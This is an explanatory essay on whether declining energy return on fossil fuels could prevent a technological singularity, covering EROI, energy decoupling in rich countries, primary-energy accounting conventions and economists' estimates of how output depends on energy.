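# Is a technological singularity feasible if the energy return on fossil fuels keeps falling?

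## What is the argument that falling energy returns rule out a singularity?

The technological singularity is a proposed period in which machine intelligence makes technical progress far faster than people could. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which extends past trends in technology into the coming decades. Some writers on energy depletion look instead at trends in oil fields and mines, and conclude that a singularity cannot happen. They argue that industrial growth needs ever more energy, that fossil fuels yield less of it as companies use up the best deposits, and that renewable sources cannot fill the gap. They expect the industrial economy to shrink before anyone can build the machines a singularity requires.

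### Power, energy and energy return

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1,000-watt heater uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy that one terawatt supplies in an hour, or a billion kilowatt-hours. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 TW, or roughly 158,000 TWh a year. A large nuclear reactor with an output of one gigawatt, a thousandth of a terawatt, supplies just under 9 TWh if it runs all year.

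Statisticians count energy at three stages. Primary energy is energy as extracted or captured, such as crude oil or coal. Final energy is what the user buys, such as petrol or electricity, and useful energy is the heat, motion or light the user gets from it. Much of the energy is lost between stages, especially where an engine or a power station turns heat into motion, so the choice of stage can affect an argument's conclusion. Corentin Biteau (2022), in the first part of *The great energy descent*, reports that solar and wind made up only 1.36% of primary energy in 2019. This comparison makes the remaining task look bigger than it is, because it is between electricity and fuels that lose much of their energy as waste heat. Biteau also points out that only about a fifth of final energy is electricity. Adding solar panels does not directly replace the fuel used in a diesel truck or a cement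 kiln.

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy delivered divided by the energy spent to obtain and deliver it. If an oil company spends the equivalent of one barrel to bring 20 barrels to market, the EROI is 20, and 19 barrels of net energy remain for the rest of society. If a poorer field takes two barrels to yield the same 20, the EROI drops to 10 and the net energy to 18. But net energy can rise even when EROI falls, if production grows enough. If the company expands the poorer field until it yields 25 barrels, it spends 2.5 and leaves society with 22.5, more than the 19 from the better field. The argument against a singularity therefore depends on a limit to how much fuel the industry can extract, as well as a declining return on each barrel.

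### What people mean by a singularity

How much energy a singularity needs depends on what the word means. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg examined nine meanings and how much energy each would require. Several have no particular energy requirement. A prediction horizon, the point beyond which people can no longer foresee events, has no link to energy use. An inflexion point, at which civilisation is halfway from where it started to where it is going, may or may not coincide with a peak in energy use. A phase transition would be a sudden reorganisation of society. Sandberg compares it with phase changes in matter, only some of which, such as the melting of ice, absorb or release a fixed amount of energy.

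Energy use could fall even as change accelerates, if efficiency improves faster than activity grows. Sandberg also considers a proposal by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson that more complex systems have more power flowing through each kilogram of their matter. Even then, a complex system's total demand could stay modest if the system is small and light.

For the question of energy supply, three cases are enough.

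In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next. This version includes Sandberg's entries for self-improving technology, intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence, whose energy profile he calls unclear. The energy need is modest if superintelligence depends on a few clever insights, but large if it takes a huge computational project that moves masses of data. In either case, the world's mines, steel mills and ports would not have to grow much, but chip factories, data centres and power stations would have to keep running for as long as the work takes.

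Explosive growth of physical industry would require much more energy. Machines would build factories, robots and power plants, which would build more of the same, so output would double far faster than in any economy so far. The closest match in Sandberg's list is what he calls a complexity disaster, which he takes from models of growing cities and financial bubbles. In these models, growth is faster than exponential until it hits a resource limit, then switches to a new kind of growth and hits the next limit sooner. Resource use climbs steeply throughout. Efficiency could reduce the energy needed for an industrial explosion, but supply would still have to grow many times over.

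Exponential growth cannot continue forever, whatever happens to oil. Sandberg extends past trends and finds that demand would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's entire output in 911 years. (His dates fit the trend in electricity use, which doubled every 19.3 years. Total energy use doubled only every 44.8 years, and at that rate the first date is nearly 600 years away.) Expanding into space would not make endless exponential growth possible. The most information that a body can hold is proportional to its mass times its radius. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light has a radius that grows with *t* and a mass that grows with *t*³, so its information can grow no faster than *t*⁴, which every exponential curve eventually overtakes.

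Sandberg concludes that a singularity's energy demand cannot be infinite, but little else. He allows for small, intense events that consume local resources, and for a quiet singularity in which advanced thinking takes very little energy.

### The argument in five premises

Writers put the case in different ways and stress different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Industrial growth needs a rising supply of energy.
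2. Fossil fuels, oil first, return less and less energy, because companies exploit the best deposits first.
3. A complex society needs a high energy return and cannot maintain itself on a low one.
4. Renewables and storage cannot replace fossil fuels well enough or soon enough.
5. Investment and industry therefore shrink before the technology for a singularity arrives.

Without premise 3, the argument implies only a lasting fall in available energy, which its proponents call an energy descent, and probably a long recession. Premise 3 adds the threat of breakdown. It draws on the work of the anthropologist Joseph Tainter and on research into net energy. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding complexity, and that further additions eventually bring smaller benefits, then none, then losses. *Overview of the EROI, a tool to measure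 energy availability* describes how researchers took up EROI to study the energy transition, focusing on a possible minimum return that a complex society requires.

Resilience's *On the cusp of collapse* (2011) argues that the systems delivering money, food and fuel have become so interdependent that they form one global system. This system can cover its high fixed costs only when it runs close to full capacity. If less energy is available, throughput falls but the fixed costs don't, so the system fails abruptly instead of contracting in an orderly way. Similar reasoning applies to railways and power grids, which cost nearly as much to maintain at half capacity as at full capacity, but how far it applies to a whole economy is uncertain. World energy use fell in 2009 and 2020 without such a collapse, although both drops were short, and a decline lasting decades would be a harsher test.

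The premises matter more for some versions of the singularity than for others. Unlimited growth is physically impossible, so the argument against a singularity that requires it needs none of these premises.

Physical industry cannot grow explosively if it needs more energy to grow (premise 1) and new sources cannot supply that energy (premise 4). The falling return on fossil fuels matters less here than one might expect, because an industry that kept doubling would quickly use up the finite stock of coal, oil and gas whatever the return on each tonne. A flat energy supply would be enough to stop the explosion, even if society did not break down. Anyone who believes in an industrial explosion therefore has to show that solar power or some other source can keep growing far beyond the point at which it has replaced fossil fuels.

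An intelligence explosion in software is much harder to exclude. It could in principle happen in a stagnant or slowly shrinking economy, as long as chip factories and data centres stayed supplied. Energy depletion would have to stop it indirectly, by reducing the investment and breaking the supply chains that AI developers depend on. For that to happen, every step in the argument would have to hold, from the link between energy and growth to the failure of renewables, and the decline would have to come early enough. A decline that started in 2040 would not prevent an intelligence explosion in 2035. A shortage of electricity for data centres could also delay AI, but that is a bottleneck in building power plants and transmission lines, and it could occur even if oil with a high energy return were plentiful.

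### Who makes the argument

*The singularity* (2008), a post on the blog Resource Insights, made an early version of the argument in the year of the oil price spike. It criticizes Kurzweil and argues that admirers of technology confuse the machines with the cheap energy that runs them. Without that energy, it says, most people could not afford the technology, and society could not have put so many people to work developing more of it. The post gives the fossil share of energy at the time as 86 percent, notes that oil discoveries kept falling, and cites Tainter for the suspicion that technology itself has reached diminishing returns. Its examples are the internal combustion engine, still dominant after a century, and fusion power, still decades away after fifty years of research. These examples show that particular technologies can stall, but they are weaker evidence about computing, which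 was improving quickly throughout the same period.

In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, published in an academic collection on the singularity, the philosopher Kent Peacock (2017) asks what climate change and resource exhaustion mean for the prospect of an intelligence explosion in the near future. He argues that Kurzweil and other singularity theorists greatly underestimate how far technology depends on a healthy biosphere. He cites Tainter and the EROI research of the ecologist Charles Hall, but his case also rests on global warming and the loss of species. He concludes that work on information technology should continue, but that nobody should count on hypothetical advances in AI to get humanity through its ecological troubles, because only human ingenuity has a record of doing so. His argument does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

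Biteau makes the longest case, in three posts and a summary published in August 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The work won a prize in a contest for criticism of the movement's assumptions. Biteau does not have a background in energy and did no original calculations. He spent more than a year collecting the work of others, particularly French specialists such as Jean-Marc Jancovici and Gaël Giraud. He set out to give the strongest case for limits instead of a balanced survey, and he warns that some of what he wrote may be incomplete or even false.

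Biteau starts from the premise that oil companies take the easiest deposits first. In *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), he expects oil production to decline before 2040, with gas and coal lasting a little longer. He cites an estimate that the share of oil's energy used to produce more oil will rise from 15% today to about half in 2050. He regards energy and economic output as very tightly linked, and thinks it very unlikely that the world as a whole can achieve absolute decoupling, in which energy use falls while output grows. Some of the studies behind this view find that energy drives growth and not the other way round, but Biteau allows that the causation probably runs in both directions. If growth also drives energy use, the close historical match between the two overstates how much output a society would lose if its energy supply fell.

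Biteau stresses that manufacturers use fossil fuels at every step in making solar panels, wind turbines and reactors. He fears a loop in which less energy means less metal, and less metal means fewer of these devices to supply energy. Time is also short, since a mine takes 7 to 15 years to go from exploration to production, a nuclear plant takes 10 to 15 years to build, and past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years. The first of the longer posts cites a calculation by the Geological Survey of Finland that replacing fossil fuels by 2050 would take more than 221,000 new power stations, compared with about 46,000 in the world in 2018. However, the number of stations is a poor measure of effort, because the same calculation requires 213 average solar farms to replace one average coal plant, and a solar farm is far simpler to build.

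Biteau argues that energy prices cannot rise forever, because buyers run out of money. This is his answer to the economist's expectation that scarcity will raise prices and higher prices will draw in investment. He cites studies in which a recession follows once energy costs reach about 10% of GDP. Societies would then lose the capacity to invest just when they needed to rebuild their energy system. Biteau never reached agreement on this with one of his reviewers, Dave Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global disasters. Most of the other disagreements over Biteau's argument depend on this one. Denkenberger tends to think that once a solution is on the market, the enormous incentive to avoid an energy shortage will make companies scale it up. Biteau thinks the limit on investment comes first, especially for smelters, mines and nuclear plants,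 which need a great deal of money long before they earn any.

Biteau puts the probability of an energy descent in the next decades above 85%, but this is not an estimate about the singularity. About AI he writes only that the consequences of a descent could prevent its development in some scenarios, which he partly welcomes because it would lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. He also suggests that forecasters estimate the chance of an energy descent "once precisely defined", so his own estimate is for an event he has not precisely defined. The term covers both a small dip in world energy use and a halving of it, which would affect a data centre very differently.

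When a reader suggested that AI needs little energy, Biteau agreed, but said a breakdown in the capacity to invest might stop it. With this concession, his argument depends mostly on premise 5. Oil depletion then affects AI only indirectly, through prices, recession and the willingness of companies and governments to keep paying for chips.

People who worry about oil and also follow AI tend to hold one of three views. Some believe that civilisation will inevitably return to a pre-industrial standard of living when high-return oil runs out. The evidence does not show that this is inevitable, even if decline is likely. Others see nothing to worry about, since oil companies do not care about EROI and predictions of peak oil have failed before. Those predictions did fail, but a company whose fields take ever more fuel to work will have higher costs whether or not it calculates EROI. A third group,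 between these two, thinks that oil shortages may force societies to simplify in some respects while they build up renewables and nuclear power early. This view is easy to accept but has few implications for AI, because partial simplification is compatible with almost any date for an intelligence explosion.

### The main replies

Critics have an answer to each premise. Several rich countries have kept growing while their energy use per person fell, which counts against the idea that growth always needs more energy. In *The Fossil Fuel Energy Cliff and the Great Oversimplification*, the writer Nafeez Ahmed disputes the views of Nate Hagens, host of the podcast *The Great Simplification*, and argues that claims that renewables mean an inevitable energy descent ignore the best research on EROI. One can also reply that the minimum energy return a complex society needs depends on how efficiently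 it uses energy, and so can fall over time. On the shortage of metals, critics point out that manufacturers can make solar cells and batteries from common materials such as silicon and iron, and that high prices push them to do so. Advanced AI might also arrive before any decline takes hold, or need too little energy for the decline to matter. The boldest reply is that an industrial explosion would produce its own energy supply as it grew, if machines can build solar plants and the power from those plants can run the factories that make more machines.

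## Why has energy use per person fallen in rich countries?

Rich countries whose energy use per person has fallen as their output grew are the main evidence against the premise that growth always needs more energy. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), an annual compilation of data on fuels and electricity, reports that world energy demand has grown six-fold in 75 years and the world economy 14-fold. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, has therefore fallen by more than half. Until 1979, output and fossil fuel use rose at the same pace. In the past decade, output has grown by 2.7% a year and fossil fuel use by 1%.

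The table below gives primary energy per person in gigajoules (GJ). One gigajoule is 278 kilowatt-hours, or roughly the energy in 29 litres of petrol. The 2015 and 2025 figures come from the Energy Institute. The figures for about 1974 are United Nations statistics from a written answer to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1977), converted from kilograms of coal.

| | About 1974 | 2015 | 2025 | Change, 2015–2025 |
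|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 337 | 281 | 270 | −4% |
| United Kingdom | 160 | 122 | 90 | −26% |
| Germany | 167 (West Germany) | 157 | 119 | −24% |
| France | 127 | 159 | 135 | −15% |
| Japan | 113 | 147 | 134 | −9% |
| China | – | 85 | 115 | +35% |
| World | – | 70 | 73 | +4% |

The UN used different accounting rules, so comparisons with the first column are rough. Energy use per person in the United States and Britain was close to its peak in the mid-1970s. France and Japan used more per person in 2015 than in 1974, so their peaks came later. Real income per person has roughly doubled or more in all five rich countries since the 1970s. It rose in all five between 2015 and 2025, though only slowly in Britain, Germany and Japan.

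When a population is growing, energy use per person can fall more easily than total use. Between 2015 and 2025, total energy supply fell by 21% in Britain, 22% in Germany, 13% in France and 12% in Japan, all of which achieved absolute decoupling. The United States did not, because its total rose by 2.5%, but its population grew faster, so supply per person fell. Across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the total fell by 2%. World supply rose by 15%, or 1.4% a year, which was slower than output growth, so the world achieved only relative decoupling.

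### Efficiency, services and heavy industry

The oil shocks of the 1970s started much of the change. By 1980 crude oil cost ten times as much, after inflation, as at the start of the 1970s. World energy intensity dropped by 3.3% that year, still the largest one-year fall in Energy Institute data going back to 1965. At first people mostly drove less, heated less or stopped buying. Lasting savings came later, from fuel-efficiency standards for vehicles and the closure of oil-fired power stations. Oil use in the EU, Britain and Japan has never exceeded its 1979 level, although their economies are much larger now. Coal, gas and nuclear power replaced part of the lost oil, but not all of it, according to the Energy Institute.

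More efficient machines can lower energy use without any loss to the user, because most machines waste much of the energy they take in. A petrol car turns 12–30% of the energy in its fuel into motion, while a typical electric car converts 77% of the energy it takes from the grid. According to Skeptical Science, a website on climate research, less than 20% of the primary energy used in transport moves people or goods.

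A law firm uses far less energy per dollar of sales than a steelworks, so energy intensity falls as services take a larger share of the economy. This shift does not by itself reduce total energy use. Suppose that industry and services each produce 50 units of output, and that industry uses 50 units of energy and services 10. If services double while industry stays the same, output rises from 100 to 150 and energy use from 60 to 70, so energy intensity falls by 22%. The growth of services can therefore explain relative decoupling, in which energy use grows more slowly than output, but total energy use falls only if machines also become more efficient or heavy industry shrinks.

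Heavy industry tends to level off as a country grows richer. A country building its first motorways, apartment blocks and power grid needs a lot of steel and cement. Once these are built, it needs steel and cement mostly for repairs and replacements. China may be reaching this stage. Its coal use was flat in 2025, partly because its steelmakers burned less, and its economy has moved from rapid heavy industrialisation towards advanced manufacturing. Its use of petrol and diesel has also stopped growing, at a third of the EU's level per person and a sixth of the American level. If other developing countries also level off early, world energy demand will grow more slowly than rich countries' history suggests.

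Some of the recent fall in Europe came from the gas crisis. Germany's energy use per person dropped by 17% between 2021 and 2023, when Russian supplies collapsed and prices soared, and it has barely changed since. Those two years account for nearly two-thirds of the German decline since 2015. Better insulation and faster building of renewables caused part of the drop, but factories also cut production and households turned down the heating. The drop is weak evidence that an economy can grow comfortably on less energy, although it does show that a rich country can lose a sixth of its primary energy in two years without the abrupt collapse that some writers on depletion expect.

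These causes overlap too much to separate cleanly. For example, when an old steelworks closes, the remaining industry is more efficient on average, services make up a larger share of the economy, and steel imports may rise.

### How much of the fall moved abroad?

A country can also cut its energy use by closing factories and importing what they used to make. European refineries, for example, processed 15 million barrels of oil a day in 1998 and 11.8 million in 2025, and many closed permanently under high carbon costs and pressure from climate policy. Europe still burns a lot of diesel, but it now buys more of it from distant refineries. The energy those refineries use appears in other countries' statistics.

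Energy use per person in China passed Britain's in 2021, even though the average Briton is several times richer. Much of the difference comes from China's own construction and heavy industry, but some comes from making goods for export.

To correct for trade, economists use consumption-based accounts, which assign the energy used in production to the country of the final buyer. They combine each country's energy data with tables of what industries buy from one another across borders. The energy used to make Chinese steel for a washing machine sold in Leeds then counts towards Britain's total, and the energy used to build a German car sold in China counts towards China's.

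Biteau objects that these accounts usually leave out the factories and infrastructure used to produce the goods, and he thinks that claims of decoupling tend to fail once analysts include them. Standard accounts do leave them out, because they treat a new factory as a purchase by the country where it stands. The cement and steel in a Chinese appliance plant therefore count as Chinese consumption, even if the plant makes only exports. This makes rich countries look less dependent on foreign energy than they are.

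Counting the energy used to make imported goods raises the estimate of rich countries' energy use in every year, including the earlier ones. To cancel a fall, the energy used to make a country's imports, minus the energy used to make its exports, must have grown by as much as its domestic energy use shrank. For the decade from 2015, that growth would have to equal 4% of current domestic energy use in the United States, 10% in Japan, 18% in France, 32% in Germany and 35% in Britain. Trade could plausibly explain all of the small American decline. It is much less likely to explain the German and British declines, because both countries already imported many manufactured goods in 2015 and the increase would have to be in addition to those.

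For the five countries, the extra net imports would have to contain about 12 exajoules (EJ) a year, where an exajoule is a billion gigajoules. That is about 15% of the rise in energy use outside the OECD over the decade, most of which served local homes, roads and industries. Biteau's objection is stronger for the years around 2000, when China's coal-fired industrialisation took off and its exports soared. Much of Britain's fall since 1974 may well reflect energy use that moved abroad in that period.

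Trade cannot distort the figures for the world as a whole, because they already include energy use in every country. Biteau's objection therefore does not weaken the case for relative decoupling. Absolute decoupling has not happened at world level, and Biteau is right that the record of rich countries cannot simply be extended to everyone else, because poor countries still have to build the housing and transport that rich ones already own.

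### How accounting can make energy use fall

Part of the decline in primary energy comes from how statisticians count it. Suppose a power station burns 100 units of coal to produce 38 units of electricity and loses the other 62 as heat. If a wind farm replaces it and supplies the same 38 units, recorded primary energy falls by 62 units, even though people get as much light, heat and motion as before. This happens because statisticians count the energy in coal before it is burned, but count wind power only as the electricity generated.

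The 38% in this example is a standard conversion factor for electricity, which the statistics website World Energy Data attributes to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, Ritchie and Rosado (2026) put average efficiency at 32% for coal plants and 45% for gas plants. Replacing coal therefore lowers primary energy by more than the example suggests, and replacing gas lowers it by less.

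Until 2024 the Energy Institute avoided this drop with the substitution method, which counted wind and solar power as the fuel a thermal power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. The 38 units of wind power then appeared as 100. The institute now counts the electricity itself and has applied this method to all past years, so its long-run series is consistent. However, the series shows steeper declines than before in countries that have built many wind and solar farms.

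Wind and solar grew from 19% of EU electricity in 2021 to 30% in 2025, an increase of about 300 TWh, or 1.1 EJ. Thermal power stations with an efficiency of 40% would have burned about 2.7 EJ of fuel to generate the same amount. If all the new wind and solar power replaced fossil fuels, it lowered primary energy by 1.6 EJ without changing the electricity supply. This would be a little over a third of the total fall in EU energy supply in those years.

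Nuclear power complicates comparisons between countries because statisticians count a reactor's heat, which is about three times the electricity it produces. Nearly half of France's primary energy is nuclear heat. Counting only the electricity, as statisticians do for wind, would remove most of the gap between France and Britain. French energy use would be about 93 GJ per person instead of 135, and Britain's about 87 instead of 90.

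The same rule overstates Germany's decline. German reactors generated about 90 TWh in 2015 and nothing in 2025. Replacing all of that output with wind and solar power would lower primary energy by about 0.65 EJ, nearly a quarter of the country's total fall, with no change in the electricity supply. In Japan, the rule understates the decline. Almost all Japanese reactors were idle in 2015 after the Fukushima accident, and those that have restarted since add more than 5 GJ per person in waste heat to the 2025 figure.

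When a country replaces coal with wind, it really does stop mining, shipping and burning the coal, so the saving is more than a trick of bookkeeping. This matters a great deal for the argument about depletion, because the country needs far less primary energy to live as it did before. But the fall in primary energy does not prove that people now use less light, heat and motion.

Final and useful energy are better guides to that. In the power-station example, final energy stays at 38 units because the user buys the same electricity as before. Final energy can still mislead when the user's machine changes. A petrol car with an efficiency of 20% needs 100 units of fuel to deliver 20 units of motion, while an electric car needs 26 units of electricity for the same motion. Switching to the electric car cuts final energy by 74 units but leaves useful energy unchanged. Ritchie and Rosado would like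 to chart final and useful energy too, but no open international dataset covers them, so most public comparisons of countries still use primary energy.

### What the reviews of decoupling found

The largest review of this research, by Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2020), covered 835 peer-reviewed studies of economic growth, resource use and emissions. Material use and carbon dioxide emissions often grew more slowly than the economy (relative decoupling), but long-term falls in resource use or emissions during economic growth (absolute decoupling) were rare. Some industrial countries had recently cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew, but the cuts were smaller when researchers counted emissions from making goods toward the countries that imported them.

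The review's most important result for energy is that useful exergy, the part of useful energy that can do work, rarely decoupled from output, even in relative terms. Primary energy decoupled from output largely to the extent that machines and power stations turned a larger share of it into useful work. There was much less evidence that economies produced more from the same amount of work. This supports Biteau's view that growth depends closely on energy, if energy is measured at the point of use. It also weakens his conclusion, because useful energy can grow while primary energy shrinks. Most of the studies are too old to show what happens when solar and wind supply a large part of total energy, which is when primary and useful energy should diverge fastest.

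The Energy Institute estimates that only a third of the world's energy supply becomes useful energy, so eliminating all waste would triple the useful energy from the same supply. No real system will achieve that, although heat pumps can beat the apparent limit for heating because they move more heat than they use in electricity. It seems reasonable to guess that electrification could double the useful energy. Over the past decade, world economic output per unit of energy has improved by about 1.3% a year, and at that pace a doubling takes about 55 years.

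Such efficiency gains could let an economy grow by 1% or 2% a year for decades, even with a flat supply of primary energy. They would leave a good deal of room for a software intelligence explosion but do little to help an explosion of physical industry. If the number of factories and robots doubled every few years, a one-time doubling of efficiency would offset only the first doubling, and each later one would need more energy.

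### Is the fall ending?

American energy use per person has stopped falling. The American Geosciences Institute reports that it dropped by 10.7% between 2007 and 2017, a period that includes a deep recession. In the eight years after 2017, it dropped by only about 1.4%, according to the Energy Institute, and it has stayed between 265 and 270 GJ since 2021.

US energy supply per person rose by 1.7% in 2025. Total supply grew by 2.2%, compared with an average of about 0.25% a year over the decade. According to the International Energy Agency's annual survey, *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), this was the second-fastest growth in US energy demand since 2000, excluding rebounds after recessions. The agency attributes it to data centres, strong industrial growth and a cold winter. Even after adjusting for temperature, Enerdata, a company that sells energy statistics, finds that US consumption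 has grown by about 1% a year since 2021, returning to its pre-pandemic level.

Data centres accounted for half of the growth in American electricity use in 2025, but a smaller share of the growth in all energy. US power generation rose by roughly 140 TWh, so data centres used about 70 TWh of the increase, or 0.25 EJ. Total energy supply rose by 1.8 EJ. The data centres' extra electricity accounted for 14% of that rise if it came from wind and solar farms, or about 44% if it came from coal plants, counting the fuel they burned.

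A switch from gas to coal also inflated the year's rise in primary energy. The price of natural gas rose by 50% in the United States, so power companies burned more coal instead, and coal use went up by 0.8 EJ. Coal plants waste more heat than gas plants, so they need about 40% more fuel to produce the same electricity. If all the extra coal replaced gas in power stations, the switch added more than 0.2 EJ, or about an eighth of the rise, without producing any more electricity. Wind and solar have the opposite accounting effect. The extra energy use from coal could disappear as soon as gas becomes cheap again.

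One year of fast growth, with a cold winter and a jump in gas prices, is not enough to establish a trend. But data centres could slow the decline in US energy use per person if they keep growing. An extra 70 TWh each year from gas plants would raise US energy supply by about 0.6% a year, enough to cancel roughly half the annual decline per person between 2007 and 2017. If the electricity came from wind and solar instead, the increase would be less than 0.3%.

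Other rich countries show no comparable turn. In 2025 energy use per person rose by 0.4% in France and 0.6% in Germany, hardly changed in Japan and fell by 1.6% in Britain. The IEA puts growth in world energy demand at 1.3%, just below the average for the previous decade, with solar power meeting an unusually large share of it.

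## Would economic growth stop if energy supply stopped growing?

An economy can grow on a flat energy supply as long as its energy intensity, the energy it uses per unit of output, keeps falling. Its growth rate is approximately the growth rate of its energy use plus the rate at which intensity falls. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts growth that year at 3.1% for the world economy and 1.3% for energy demand, so intensity fell by about 1.8%. If energy demand had stayed flat and intensity had fallen just as fast, the economy would have grown by about 1.8%.

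Intensity often falls more slowly than that. The IEA puts the average decline at about 1.3% a year for 2019–2024, and its *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) reports progress of only 1% before the recovery in 2025. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that output grew by 3.1% a year and primary energy by 2.0% from 1971 to 2018, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. A flat energy supply would therefore allow growth of roughly 1% to 2% a year. World population is growing by a little under 1% a year, so average income would rise slowly or hardly at all. At 1.3% a year, the world economy would be 47% larger after 30 years, while at 3.1% it would be two and a half times as large. If intensity fell by 1.3% a year, energy supply could shrink at about the same rate before output began to fall.

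This arithmetic assumes that energy intensity would keep falling at the same pace regardless of supply. Scarcity would make energy more expensive, giving firms a reason to save more of it. But a shortage could also leave machines idle, and firms with falling sales are slow to buy efficient new equipment. Economists and physicists disagree about which effect would dominate because they disagree about how strongly output depends on energy.

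### How much output does a cut in energy cost?

Economists measure this dependence with the output elasticity of energy, the percentage change in output when energy use changes by 1% and all other inputs stay the same. The standard view is that the elasticity equals energy's share of total costs. Suppose a bakery makes £1,000 worth of bread a day and its costs are also £1,000, including £70 for energy. The baker would keep buying energy until another 1%, which costs 70p, added only 70p worth of bread. That is 0.07% of output, so the elasticity is 0.07, which equals energy's 7% share of costs.

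*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the rule for research inputs, and the same steps work for energy. A firm that minimizes its costs buys energy *E* until the energy price *p* equals *μ* × ∂*Y*/∂*E*, where *Y* is output and *μ* is the cost of producing one more unit of it. Multiplying both sides by *E* gives the energy bill, *pE* = *μE* × ∂*Y*/∂*E*. If doubling every input doubles output, total cost is *μY*. Dividing the energy bill by total cost gives (*E*/*Y*) × ∂*Y*/∂*E*, so energy's share of total cost equals the elasticity of output with respect to energy.

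*Thermodynamic Laws, Economic Methods and the Productive Power of Energy* (Kümmel, Ayres and Lindenberger) puts energy's share of costs at about 5%. *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth* (David Stern, 2010) gives a figure close to 10% of GDP for Sweden. If energy's share is 7%, a 10% cut in energy lowers output by about 0.7%.

Biophysical economists, who start from the physics of production, think the loss would be much larger. *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium* (Kümmel and Lindenberger, 2014) found that in Germany, Japan and the United States in the second half of the twentieth century, the elasticity of output was far above the cost share for energy and far below it for labour. If the elasticity for energy were 0.5, a 10% cut in energy would reduce output by about 5%. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr reach a similar view by treating useful work as an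 input alongside capital and labour. Charles Hall and his colleagues go further and argue that innovations raise productivity mainly by letting people use more energy.

The two sides get their numbers in different ways. The cost-share figure comes from what firms spend, on the assumption that they can adjust their energy use freely. An elasticity of 0.5 with a cost share of 7% would mean that an extra £1 spent on energy produced about £7 of output, and it is hard to see why firms wouldn't then buy more energy. The best answer is that they can't use more energy without more machines. A factory already running at full capacity gains nothing from extra electricity. But then much of the £7 comes from the machines and the energy together, so the comparison should also include the cost of the machines.

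The biophysical figures come from fitting equations to decades of data in which energy use and output rose together. Some of that rise happened because richer people bought more energy, and the fitted equations can wrongly count this as growth caused by energy. In Ayres and Warr's model, as Stern describes it, technical progress acts only by getting more useful work out of each unit of energy. The model doesn't account separately for better management or better-trained workers, so some of the growth they produce is probably also counted as a contribution from energy.

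Germany's gas crisis provides a rough check on how much output depends on energy. At an elasticity of 0.5, the 17% drop in energy use per person should have cut output by about 9%, but output barely changed. However, Germany could import fertiliser and other energy-intensive goods, which the world as a whole cannot do.

### When energy is scarce and when it is abundant

Stern takes a position between the two camps: energy limits growth strongly when it is scarce and only weakly when it is abundant. He starts from thermodynamics, which sets a minimum amount of energy for moving or transforming matter. No quantity of machines or labour can reduce that minimum to zero. He then adds energy to the standard growth model of Robert Solow, in which output depends on capital, labour and technology. In simplified notation, his formula is

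*Y* = [(1 − *γ*)*V*^*φ* + *γ*(*AE*)^*φ*]^(1/*φ*), with *φ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *V* is the combined contribution of capital and labour, *A* is how efficiently the economy uses energy, and *γ* sets the weight of energy. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily capital and labour can replace energy. If *σ* is 0, the economy needs energy in fixed proportion to capital and labour. If it is 1, energy's share of costs stays constant. Stern argues that *σ* is below 1, which means energy's share of costs grows as energy becomes scarcer.

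The table shows how much output falls if energy is cut while capital, labour and technology stay the same, assuming energy's initial cost share is 7%. The last two rows apply Stern's formula, with values of *σ* close to the highest and lowest he quotes from a review of studies on replacing energy with capital.

| | 10% less energy | 50% less energy |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity always 0.07 | −0.7% | −5% |
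| Elasticity always 0.5 | −5% | −29% |
| Stern's formula, easier substitution (*σ* = 0.85) | −0.7% | −5% |
| Stern's formula, hard substitution (*σ* = 0.2) | −0.9% | −16% |

If other inputs can't easily replace energy, a small cut in energy supply reduces output only slightly, as the cost-share view predicts. But halving the supply raises energy's share of costs from 7% to about 55%, and the elasticity of output with respect to energy rises with it. Each further cut then reduces output about as much as the biophysical economists expect. So energy's low cost share today is poor evidence that a large fall in supply would be harmless.

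The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. Stern suggests that the low estimates of substitution apply to the short run and the high ones to the long run. A furnace or an airliner needs roughly the same amount of fuel throughout its life, but its owner can replace it with a more efficient one. A 50% cut spread over 40 years would probably do much less harm than the same cut over five.

Swedish history supports a *σ* below 1. In 1800 spending on energy, including food for workers and animals, was equivalent to about 90% of GDP. By 2000 it was near 10%, so energy's share of costs has not been constant. Stern also cites the historian Tony Wrigley's comparison of Britain with the Netherlands before industrialisation. Both countries had the institutions for growth, but the limited supply of renewable energy held back Dutch investment, while coal removed that limit in Britain. Stern and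 Kander (2011) think economists leave energy out of their growth models because it has been abundant and cheap in rich countries in recent decades.

Stern does not think substitution could go on forever, because building and maintaining efficient machines also takes energy. He cites a study of the American forest products industry between 1958 and 1984, in which the energy needed to make new equipment offset a significant part of the fuel the equipment saved, and in some years exceeded it. Eventually, either energy supply or energy efficiency has to rise for growth to continue.

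### Does energy use drive growth or follow it?

If energy use merely follows growth, the close match between the two is little help in predicting what a shortage would do. Researchers have tried to determine whether it does with Granger causality tests. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other. This doesn't prove that the first causes the second. For example, a company planning to expand may order fuel before it produces anything, so the fuel order predicts the growth without causing it.

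Early tests compared only energy use and GDP. Stern reports that the results were generally inconclusive, and that where researchers found a clear direction of causality, it mostly ran from output to energy. He attributes this to missing inputs such as capital. If firms use less energy but more capital, output may stay the same, so a test that leaves out capital cannot detect energy's contribution. Many early studies also applied standard significance levels to series that drift upwards over time, where those levels can be wrong.

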